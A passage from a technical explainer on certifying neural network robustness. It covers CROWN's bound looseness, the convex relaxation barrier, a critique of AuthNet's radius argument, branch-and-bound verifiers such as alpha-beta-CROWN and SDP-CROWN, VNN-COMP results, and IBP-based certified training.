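The upper bound is $4R$ by symmetry, so CROWN's range for the output is four times as wide as the true range. A second block starts from pre-activation bounds of $\pm 4R$ and ends with $\pm 16R$. The bounds grow this way even with a full backward pass to the input.

Suppose a classifier has one input $x$, the example is $x_0 = 0$, and the predicted class's score exceeds the only other class's score by $1 + x$. The true radius is 1, and CROWN certifies it exactly because the classifier is linear. Inserting one of these blocks after the input reduces the certified radius to 1/4, and inserting two reduces it to 1/16. The blocks don't change the network's scores for any input, so the true radius remains 1.

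The adaptive slope causes part of the gap. With slope $a$ for the lower lines, each block widens the range by a factor of $1.5 + |3a - 0.5|$. Fast-Lin's slope of 1/2 gives a factor of 2.5. The best slope, 1/6, still gives a factor of 1.5, so the certified radius would be 2/3 after one block and 4/9 after two.

### Relaxing neurons one at a time

The remaining factor of 1.5 appears because the relaxation treats each neuron separately. At $y = 0$, the lines around $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ each permit any output from 0 to $R/2$. The relaxation therefore allows $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ to be 0 while $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ is $R/2$, and the block would then return $-1.5R$. In the real network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-y) = y$, so the two outputs are equal at $y = 0$.

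A verifier that relaxed the two neurons together could add the constraint that their outputs differ by exactly $y$, and its bounds for the block would be exact. CROWN has no such constraint. In a wide layer, thousands of unstable neurons may each contribute close to their largest error, even if no single input produces all of those errors at once.

### The convex relaxation barrier

One might hope that a better choice of lines would recover most of the loss. There is a limit to this, because the best possible relaxation of a single ReLU is known. If an unstable neuron has input $y$ and output $h$, it is the triangle

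$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge y, \qquad h \le \frac{u(y-l)}{u-l}.$$

The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over $[l,u]$. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the problem of minimising the predicted class's lead into a linear program, which a solver can solve exactly.

CROWN's lower bound cannot exceed the linear program's minimum if both use the same pre-activation bounds. CROWN's upper line is the top side of the triangle. Its lower line $ay$ follows from the two lower sides, because a number that is at least 0 and at least $y$ is also at least $ay$ for any $a$ between 0 and 1. Every point that the linear program allows therefore satisfies CROWN's inequalities, so CROWN's lower bound holds there too. In the worked example the two bounds are equal, because minimising $h_1 - h_2$ raises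 $h_2$ to its upper line, which CROWN also uses. The linear program therefore also certifies 5/12.

Narrower pre-activation bounds make the triangles smaller, so the strongest version of this method also solves linear programs for the hidden neurons. Weng and colleagues ran it on two toy MNIST networks, with two and three layers of 20 neurons:

| Network and norm | Fast-Lin | Best triangle bound | True radius | Attack |
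|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×20, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3×20, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2×20, $\ell_2$ | 0.628 | 0.918 | – | 1.196 |
| 3×20, $\ell_2$ | 0.465 | 0.710 | – | 1.226 |

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best triangle bound improved on Fast-Lin by only 3% and 7%, and the true radius was still 2.4 and 2.8 times as large, a gap that better lines could not have closed.

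For the $\ell_2$ norm, by contrast, the best triangle bound was 46% and 53% larger than Fast-Lin's. The exact solver, Reluplex, handles only the $\ell_\infty$ norm here, so the comparison with the true radius uses the attack distance, which the true radius cannot exceed. The best triangle bound was therefore at least 77% and 58% of the true radius. These results show that a fast method's bound can be much smaller than the best triangle bound, and that the gap depends on the norm.

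The full linear-programming method was too slow for any of the larger networks in the same experiments. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that all the verifiers they knew of that were based on linear relaxations fit into one framework. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound that the framework allows for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, some normally and some for robustness.

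The best bound did not significantly narrow the gap between the existing verifiers and PGD attacks. Salman and colleagues concluded that the whole class of methods faces an inherent barrier. CROWN belongs to this class, so better slopes for its lines cannot overcome this barrier.

Their result doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the relaxation and how much from the attack, because PGD may miss the nearest adversarial example. On the toy networks, the exact solver gives the true radius, so the two can be separated. With two layers, 94% of the $\ell_\infty$ gap between the best triangle bound and the attack lay below the true radius and so came from the relaxation. With three layers, 77% did, and the attack found a radius 19% larger than the true one. These shares may differ on larger networks, where the true radius is unknown.

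The barrier applies only to methods that use the triangle, not to every method that treats neurons one at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation of a single neuron, which uses the neuron's individual inputs rather than only their sum. Suppose a neuron has input $y = x_1 + x_2$ and output $h$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each between $-1$ and 1. The triangle gives $h \le (y+2)/2$, so at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ it permits an output of 1, although the neuron outputs 0. The inequalities $h \le 1 + x_1$ and $h \le 1 + x_2$ also hold over this range, and the second forces $h$ to be 0 at that point. On a standard set of benchmark networks, a fast propagation method built on such inequalities outperformed the strongest method that the triangle allows.

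### Certified radii and attacks in 2018

The earliest measurements of CROWN's looseness on larger networks come from the original papers. Zhang and colleagues reused the networks, test images and rival classes from the Fast-Lin experiments, so the two methods' results can be compared directly. The table gives $\ell_\infty$ radii averaged over 100 images, with one random rival class per image. "4×1024" means four layers of 1,024 neurons.

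| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack | Attack ÷ CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×1024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 0.1291 | 3.9 |
| MNIST 3×1024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 0.1484 | 5.8 |
| MNIST 4×1024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 0.1303 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 5×2048 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 0.0235 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 6×2048 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 0.0187 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 7×1024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0218 | 12.9 |

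On the MNIST networks, CROWN's certified radius fell by a factor of 3.4 between two layers and four, while the attack distance hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that the bounds became looser with depth while the networks' robustness stayed about the same.

The last column is only an upper limit on CROWN's looseness, because the nearest adversarial example may be closer than the one the attack found. CLEVER, which estimates the radius from sampled gradients without any guarantee, provides a rough check. On the toy networks, its estimate was a little over half the true $\ell_\infty$ radius. On the 4×1024 network, it was 0.0793, about eight times CROWN's radius. If that estimate is also too low, most of the gap between CROWN's radius and the attack's comes from CROWN.

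The comparison also depends on the rival class. On the same network, the attack needed a perturbation of 0.0864 to reach the runner-up class and 0.1680 to reach the least likely one. CROWN's certified radii for those classes were 0.00861 and 0.01096. The attack distance nearly doubled while the certified radius rose by only 27%, so CROWN's radii are a poor measure of how much harder one class is to reach than another.

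CROWN improves on Fast-Lin by 19 to 26% on the 4×1024 MNIST and 7×1024 CIFAR-10 networks across the three norms, which is small compared with these gaps. On the MNIST networks, the gain in the $\ell_\infty$ norm increased with depth, from 9% with two layers to 16% with three and 21% with four.

On one processor core, CROWN took 3.5 to 3.8 seconds per image on the 4×1024 network and 17 to 22 seconds on the 7×1024 CIFAR-10 network.

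Both methods still gave much larger radii than an older certificate, which multiplies together a measure of how much each layer can stretch its input. On the 4×1024 network, the older certificate gave an $\ell_\infty$ radius of about 0.00001, roughly a thousandth of CROWN's.

Training can change the certified radius even more than depth does. Weng and colleagues ran Fast-Lin on three versions of the 4×1024 network. The normally trained version had an average certified radius of 0.0082. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, raised it to 0.0205. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, raised it to 0.112. The adversarially trained network's true radius is therefore at least 0.112 on average, but this doesn't prove that adversarial training increased the true radius. The normally trained network's average true radius could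 be anything up to the attack distance of 0.1303, so adversarial training may only have made the bounds tighter.

### AuthNet's argument from a small radius

*AuthNet* draws a security conclusion from a comparison of this kind. Its aim is to make a stolen classifier useless to anyone without a secret key. The key consists of a mask and an offset, which turn an image $x$ into

$$x' = \text{mask} \times x + \text{offset}.$$

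The method fine-tunes the later layers of a trained network on keyed images with correct labels and plain images with random labels. On MNIST, a fine-tuned LeNet, which is a small convolutional network, was 98.4% accurate on keyed images and 15.6% on plain ones.

The paper also claims that even a slightly wrong key fails. As evidence, it uses CROWN to find the $\varepsilon$ at which the output-bound gap around a keyed image reaches zero, and treats that $\varepsilon$ as the radius of the region where the key works. On 100 MNIST images, this radius was 0.00492, compared with 0.02554 for a standard LeNet. The paper calls this a nearly tenfold increase in sensitivity to the key, but the ratio is about 5.2.

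A certified radius is a lower bound on the true robust radius. A certified radius of 0.00492 proves that the network correctly classifies every input within that distance of the original input, but it doesn't rule out a larger radius. The true radius could be 0.005 or 0.1. Showing that the robust region is small requires an upper bound on its size.

The certificate proves that a key can be slightly wrong and still work. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the key's mask and offset are each wrong by at most 0.00246 at every pixel. Each pixel of the keyed image then moves by at most 0.00492, so an image with a certified radius of 0.00492 still gets the right label.

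Comparing the fine-tuned network with the standard LeNet doesn't make the argument valid, because CROWN's bounds may be looser on the fine-tuned network. In the block example above, the certified radius fell by a factor of four while the network's scores stayed the same for every input. On the MNIST networks, it fell by a factor of 3.4 with almost no change in the attack distance. A drop by a factor of 5.2 is not much larger. Fine-tuning on random labels could loosen the bounds, since a network that fits those labels has to give unrelated answers to similar images, which may require larger weights.

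The true region may well have shrunk too. For LeNet, the paper keeps the mask's entries below 0.5, so two keyed images differ at each pixel by less than half as much as the originals. If the new network classified every keyed image exactly as the standard network classifies the original, its true radius would be less than half as large. This argument rests only on the key's design, and CROWN's radii do not confirm it.

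### Certifying that a wrong key fails

*AuthNet* also uses CROWN around images with wrong keys, and here the certificate supports the claim. The researchers applied 20 random keys to test images. For each misclassified image, they looked for the $\varepsilon$ at which the upper bound on the correct class's score meets the lower bound on the predicted class's score. At any smaller $\varepsilon$, the correct class's score stays below the predicted class's, so the network misclassifies every input in the ball. It may still switch to a different wrong class, because the test compares only these two. The claim holds even if the bounds are loose, although the certified ball is then smaller than it could be.

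The researchers also estimate that inputs the network misclassifies fill 70 to 80% of the space. This figure has a much weaker basis because they read it off a plot. They made the plot by sampling 100 points from each ball and drawing them alongside correctly keyed images with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

t-SNE tries to keep neighbouring points together, but it does not preserve volume. The plot also contained 186,200 points from wrong keys and only 10,000 from the right one, so wrong keys would probably have filled most of it in any case. The certified balls themselves cover almost nothing. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 fills at most $0.2^{784}$, or about $10^{-548}$, of the space of possible images.

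### What would show that the accepted region is small

A successful attack near a keyed image would give the missing upper bound on the true radius there. The standard LeNet has an average certified radius of 0.02554, so its true average radius is at least that large. If attacks on the same 100 keyed images succeeded at an average distance below 0.02554, they would prove that the robust region around keyed images is smaller on average. To prove a ratio of 5.2, the average distance would have to be about 0.0049, which is roughly the radius CROWN certifies. A complete verifier could also settle the question by computing the true radius of both networks, if it finished in time.

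Even a small true radius would not show that slightly wrong keys fail. The radius is the distance to the nearest misclassified input, which may lie in one unusual direction, and a key error of the same size in another direction might do no harm. The direction of the nearest misclassified input can also differ from image to image, whereas a wrong key applies the same mask and offset to every image. The direct test is to change the key by a fixed amount, measure accuracy over many images, and repeat with larger changes.

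*AuthNet*'s attack experiments come closest to measuring the region around the real key, though on different networks. An attacker with 10% of the training data optimised a fake key for VGG13, a larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and reached 70.9% accuracy. The real key gives 87.0% and no key gives 23.0%. A cruder attack used the average difference between 100 plain images and their keyed versions as a key, and reached 42.3%. The paper reports the accuracy of these keys but not their distance from the real one, so the experiments don't measure the region itself. They do show that VGG13 can work fairly well without the exact key.

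## Getting a larger certified radius: tighter bounds and networks trained for certification

A tighter verifier can raise an existing network's certified radius, but only up to that network's true robust radius. Training a new network for certification can raise the true radius too, but the new network usually classifies fewer unperturbed images correctly.

The binary search for the radius stays the same with a tighter verifier, but at each $\varepsilon$ it uses a higher margin bound than CROWN's. The search treats a timeout as a failed test, so the radius it returns is still valid.

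### Optimising the slopes: α-CROWN

Instead of fixing each unstable neuron's lower slope with the adaptive rule, α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. Let $\alpha$ be the list of all of them, and let $g(\alpha)\cdot x + h(\alpha)$ be the linear function that the backward pass produces. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, write the search for the best bound as

$$\min_{x \in B}\, f_c(x) - f_t(x) \;\ge\; \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\; \min_{x \in B}\; g(\alpha)\cdot x + h(\alpha),$$

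where $B$ is the perturbation ball. The search uses gradient ascent:

1. Start from CROWN's adaptive slopes, or any others between 0 and 1.
2. Run the backward pass and apply the dual-norm formula to get a margin bound.
3. Differentiate that bound with respect to every slope. The backward pass consists of ordinary matrix operations, so standard machine-learning software does this automatically.
4. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, reset it to the nearer end.
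5. Repeat until the bound is positive or the steps run out, and keep the highest bound found.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound is valid at every step of the optimization. Stopping early or getting stuck can weaken the certificate but not invalidate it.

In the earlier example, $x$ lies between $-1$ and 3 and the lead is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$. The adaptive rule starts the search at slope 1, where the bound is $-0.5$. For any slope $a$ above 1/2, the bound is $1/2 - a$, so its derivative is $-1$ and the search lowers the slope. With a step size of 0.1, five steps bring the slope to 1/2 and the bound to 0, the true minimum of the lead.

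The slopes also affect the pre-activation bounds of later hidden neurons, and a neuron can have a different slope in each of those calculations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with the splitting and cutting-plane methods below. It optimises the hidden layers' bounds and the final bound together. This joint optimisation narrows the triangles around the unstable neurons, but the convex relaxation barrier still applies to α-CROWN.

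### Splitting neurons: branch and bound

Slope optimisation does not increase the certified radius of the two-neuron example network, which stays at 5/12, while the true radius is 1/2. The lead of class $c$ is $h_1 - h_2$. For the unstable second neuron, the lower bound on this lead uses only the upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

Splitting the second neuron into its two cases closes this gap:

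- If $z_2 \ge 0$, the neuron is active and $h_2 = z_2$. The lead is $z_1 - z_2 = 2x_2$, which is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ over the ball.
- If $z_2 \le 0$, the neuron is inactive and $h_2 = 0$. The lead is $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least $1.5 - 2\varepsilon$ over the ball.

Every input in the ball falls under one of these cases, so the margin is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ everywhere. This bound reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the true robust radius. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, the split raises the bound from $-0.1$ to $0.1$.

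A larger network has many unstable neurons, and splitting all of them at once would produce far too many cases. Branch and bound splits them gradually:

1. Compute a margin bound for the whole ball. If it is positive, the prediction is certified.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
3. Compute a bound for each subproblem, and discard every subproblem whose bound is positive.
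4. Split another neuron in the subproblems that remain, usually starting with those that have the lowest bounds.
5. Stop when no subproblem remains, when an attack finds an input that changes the prediction, or when time runs out.

The choice of neuron in step 2 can't affect soundness, but it greatly affects the number of subproblems. *E-Globe* (2026) describes most existing rules for choosing it as heuristics that estimate how much each split would improve the bound.

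A verifier can also split the input region. In the example network, cutting the ball along $x_2 = 0.5$ works as well as splitting the neuron. In the lower half, $x_1$ is never below $x_2$ if $\varepsilon \le 0.5$, so the second neuron is always active and the bound is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. In the upper half, CROWN's margin bound is still 2/3 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the linear bounds tighten as the pieces shrink, and that a graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. Input splitting suits controllers with few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each input's range would give $2^{3072}$ pieces, so verifiers usually split neurons for images.

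### Carrying the split constraints: β-CROWN

In the inactive case above, the bound of $1.5 - 2\varepsilon$ is lower than it needs to be. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it is 0.7, which the lead $x_1 + x_2$ reaches at $(0.6, 0.1)$. But $z_2$ is 0.5 there, so the neuron is active and the input doesn't belong to the inactive case. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that a neuron split may not tighten the bounds directly, because ordinary bound propagation can't pass on the constraint that the split creates (here, $z_2 \le 0$).

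β-CROWN adds the constraint to the bound with a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative number $\beta$. Let $F(x)$ be a lower bound on the lead. In the case $z_i \ge 0$,

$$\min_{x \in B,\; z_i(x) \ge 0} F(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in B}\; \big(F(x) - \beta\, z_i(x)\big) \quad \text{for every } \beta \ge 0.$$

Wherever the constraint holds, $\beta z_i(x)$ is at least zero, so subtracting it cannot raise the function. Taking the minimum over the whole ball, rather than only the part where the constraint holds, cannot raise the minimum either. For the case $z_i \le 0$, the verifier adds $\beta z_i(x)$ instead.

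The backward pass changes only slightly. At a neuron that the verifier has split, the output is exactly $z_i$ or 0, so no bounding lines are needed. The verifier then subtracts $\beta$ from the coefficient on $z_i$ in the active case, or adds $\beta$ to it in the inactive case, and continues to the layer below. Gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers $\beta$ along with the slopes and resets any negative multiplier to zero. Any nonnegative multiplier gives a valid bound, as does any permitted slope.

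In the inactive case of the example at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the function becomes

$$x_1 + x_2 + \beta(x_1 - x_2) = (1+\beta)x_1 + (1-\beta)x_2.$$

For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, its minimum over the ball is $0.7 + 0.5\beta$. The best choice, $\beta = 1$, gives 1.2, which is the true minimum of the lead among inputs with $z_2 \le 0$. The certified radius doesn't change here because the active case has the smaller lead, but in another network the extra 0.5 could increase it.

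These multipliers make verification complete for ReLU networks. Once every unstable neuron in a subproblem has a fixed state, the network is linear there and minimising the lead is a linear program. By duality, the best multipliers give its exact minimum. If no input satisfies the subproblem's constraints, the bound grows without limit as the multipliers increase, and the verifier discards the subproblem. There are finitely many fully split subproblems, so the search must end, though it may take far longer than any practical time limit.

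β-CROWN's main gain is speed, since branch and bound with linear programs was already complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that the multipliers remove the need to solve a linear program for each subproblem. A graphics card can instead bound thousands of subproblems in parallel with large matrix multiplications.

For sigmoid, tanh and attention layers, α,β-CROWN splits the input range of a nonlinear operation. The bounding lines are tighter on each part, but the function is still curved, so no finite number of splits makes the relaxation exact. The search can still succeed if the true lead is well above zero.

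### Cutting planes: GCP-CROWN

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation can violate. Adding it removes impossible combinations of neuron values. GCP-CROWN extends the multiplier method from split constraints to general linear constraints, including those that link several neurons.

The block from the previous section shows how this works. It returns $3(h_+ - h_-) - 2y$, where $h_+ = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, $h_- = \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ and $y$ lies between $-R$ and $R$. With the adaptive slopes, CROWN's lower bound is $-4R$, although the block merely returns $y$. The real neurons always satisfy $h_+ - h_- - y \ge 0$. Subtracting this constraint with a multiplier of 3 gives

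$$3(h_+ - h_-) - 2y - 3(h_+ - h_- - y) = y.$$

The lower bound becomes $-R$, which is exact. In the classifier that contained one such block, the certified radius would rise from 1/4 to the true value of 1. Better slopes for the lower lines could raise it only to 2/3.

Nobody knows in advance which constraints will be useful for a trained network. According to Chiu and colleagues, GCP-CROWN and its successor BICCOS try to find them with a mixed-integer programming solver. BICCOS also derives constraints from the branch-and-bound search itself. For example, suppose the verifier has already certified every input for which neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. If $p_i$ is 1 when neuron $i$ is active and 0 when it is inactive, the inequality $p_1 \le p_2$ excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

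### Dependencies under ℓ2 perturbations: SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues found that bound propagation is unusually loose for $\ell_2$ balls. CROWN minimises its final linear function over the ball exactly, but it sets the lines that bound each neuron's activation using only that neuron's range. Together, these ranges form a box. If $n$ values each vary by up to $\rho$, the box's corners are $\sqrt{n}\,\rho$ from its centre, while the ball extends only to $\rho$.

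Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 around zero, and a network's lead depends on them through $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Each input ranges over $[-1,1]$, so the upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ is $(x_i+1)/2$, and the lower bound on the lead is $-(x_1+x_2)/2 - 1$. The minimum of this bound over the ball is about $-1.707$. The true minimum is $-\sqrt{2}$, or about $-1.414$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot both equal 1.

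SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and improves the constant. For neurons with weights $c$ whose inputs lie within $\ell_2$ distance $\rho$ of $\hat{x}$, Chiu and colleagues prove that

$$c\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\ge\; g\cdot x - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\lambda\big(\rho^2 - \|\hat{x}\|_2^2\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\|\phi\|_2^2\Big),$$

$$v = g + \lambda\hat{x}, \qquad \phi_i = \min\{0,\; v_i,\; c_i - v_i\},$$

for any coefficients $g$ and any $\lambda > 0$. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$. It changes the constant from $-1$ to about $-0.707$, and the bound becomes exactly $-\sqrt{2}$.

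They derive the formula from semidefinite programming (SDP), a form of optimisation over matrices that can represent products of neuron values. One can also check the formula with the argument behind β-CROWN, using $\lambda/2$ as the multiplier on the constraint $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \le \rho^2$. The resulting expression is a sum with one term per neuron, so each term has a simple exact minimum.

Standard SDP verifiers use a matrix with $n^2$ entries for a layer of $n$ neurons, and their running time grows roughly as $n^3$. SDP-CROWN adds only one number, $\lambda$, per layer and optimises it together with α-CROWN's slopes. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a layer of ReLU neurons with inputs centred on zero, the new constant is the best possible for the given slopes and improves on the old one by at most a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

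They tested the method on 200 images per network with one graphics card. The table shows certified accuracy, with average time per image in brackets. The attack column shows the share of images that the network classified correctly both before and after the PGD attack, so no sound verifier can certify a larger share.

| Network and $\ell_2$ radius | Attack | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
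| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% (173 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% (17 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 81.5% (12 s) |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 84% | 0% (66 s) | 0% (309 s) | 79.5% (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 55.5% | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 20% (210 s) | 49% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 59.5% | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (290 s) | 49.5% (16 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 35.5% (96 s) | 42.5% (10 s) |
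| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 24/255 | 52.5% | 6% (4.4 s) | 18% (225 s) | 43.5% (9 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep, 24/255 | 50.5% | 22.5% (9.2 s) | 31% (133 s) | 46% (25 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (286 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |

The largest network, the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN certified more images than GCP-CROWN on every network except the small MNIST MLP. On that MLP, a full semidefinite program certified 53% of the images, more than either method, but it took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other networks.

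SDP-CROWN's advantage may be smaller on normally trained networks. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of their test networks to limit how much each layer can stretch its input. On these networks, multiplying the layers' stretch factors together certified more images than α-CROWN in all nine cases, including 47.5% of images on the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge. On a normally trained network in the 2018 experiments, this kind of certificate was far weaker than CROWN's.

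*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a later version of the method, which also outperforms β-CROWN and BICCOS on the paper's $\ell_2$ benchmarks without splitting. The paper also combines this version with branch and bound, keeping the SDP multipliers fixed at the values that were best for the whole ball.

### What current verifiers can prove

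The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on the same problems every year. α,β-CROWN won the top-score award at VNN-COMP (2021). The competition has since grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools.

Every problem has a time limit, and the organisers run the tools on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none if it fails to answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

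α,β-CROWN came first in 2026 with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck was close behind with 2,278.6. Its developers built it over two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it also combines bound propagation with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers recorded one answer from it as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

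Its results varied considerably between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
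| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CNNs trained for certification | – | 6 min on average | 38 of 60 |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. It took from seconds to days per problem and never finished some of them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds each for most of the problems, on much newer hardware.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how difficult verification is. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has only 18 properties, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values. The result therefore doesn't show that α,β-CROWN can certify networks of that size at the perturbation sizes common for CIFAR-10.

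Transformers are much harder to verify. The ones in the competition have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At $\varepsilon = 1/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of the 200 problems. Its success rate on unselected images would be higher, because the benchmark's designers removed problems that CROWN-like bounds solved easily. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but α,β-CROWN's count is the safer figure. The designers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier, because they also removed images for which an attack succeeded.

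A simple baseline called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much splitting and cutting planes contribute. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if all three fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. (SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, so part of the difference may come from hardware.)

The difference was also large on Relusplitter, where α,β-CROWN proved 96 properties and SuperSimple proved 28. This benchmark includes networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons without changing what they compute, much like the blocks in the previous section.

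### Training a network for certification

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the correct class's score is well above the others. Certified training computes the loss from margin bounds instead, so that the weights also change in ways that make the network easier to certify. For a correct class $c$ with margin bounds $M_t(\varepsilon)$ against its rivals, the usual verified loss is

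$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{t \ne c} e^{-M_t(\varepsilon)}\Big).$$

Because each $M_t$ is a lower bound on the lead, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ is at least as large as the loss on any input in the ball. Adversarial training uses the loss on an input found by an attack, and this loss may be smaller than the worst-case loss in the ball.

IBP is the simplest source of margin bounds. Its training loss combines the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$ with the verified loss:

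$$\kappa\,\mathcal{L} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

Early in training, IBP's bounds can be so loose that the verified loss makes learning unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised $\varepsilon$ gradually to its final value while lowering $\kappa$ from 1 towards 0. This schedule took hundreds of passes through the training data, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

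CROWN-IBP provides tighter bounds during this period. The training loss uses a mixture of its margin bound and the pure IBP bound:

$$M_t = w\,M_t^{\text{CROWN-IBP}} + (1-w)\,M_t^{\text{IBP}}.$$

The mixture is a valid lower bound because both parts are. Training starts with $w = 1$, and $w$ falls to 0 as $\varepsilon$ rises, so the network finishes with pure IBP bounds. (The original notation for $w$ is $\beta$, which has nothing to do with β-CROWN's multipliers.)

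In the example network at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the ordinary loss at $x_0$ is 0.31. The CROWN-IBP margin bound of 0.05 gives a verified loss of 0.67, while the IBP margin bound of $-0.6$ gives 1.04. Halfway through the transition, the mixed bound of $-0.275$ gives a verified loss of 0.84.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Kaulen and colleagues report that the leading training methods rely on IBP, even though other methods give tighter bounds, which are closer to the true worst case. This is probably because training needs a bound that changes predictably with the weights, and CROWN's bound often doesn't.

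One difficulty in training with CROWN is that its bound can jump as the network's parameters change. Let the lead be $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, with $z$ ranging from $b-1$ to $b+1$ for an adjustable bias $b$. At $b = 0.01$, the upper end is further from zero than the lower end, so the adaptive rule sets the slope to 1 and the lower bound is $-0.99$. At $b = -0.01$, the rule sets the slope to 0 and the bound is 0. Following the gradient at $b = 0.01$ raises $b$, although lowering it by 0.02 would improve the bound far more. IBP's bound is 0 at both values.

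Fixing the lower slopes at 0 removes these jumps, but CROWN's bounds can still be very sensitive to the weights. The slope of each upper line is the ratio $u/(u-l)$, and the pre-activation bounds in deeper layers depend on the ratios in earlier layers. A small change to an early weight can alter lines throughout the network, so a gradient may be accurate only for very small training steps. IBP adds and multiplies weights without computing such ratios.

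IBP's bounds also get tighter during training. Training can lower the verified loss by making more neurons inactive over the whole ball, and IBP is exact for those neurons. However, the network also loses some of its capacity to fit the data.

How much CROWN-IBP helps depends on the perturbation size. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the final value of $w$ on CIFAR-10. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the best networks still used a substantial share of the CROWN-IBP bound at the end of training, but at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ they needed a final $w$ close to zero.

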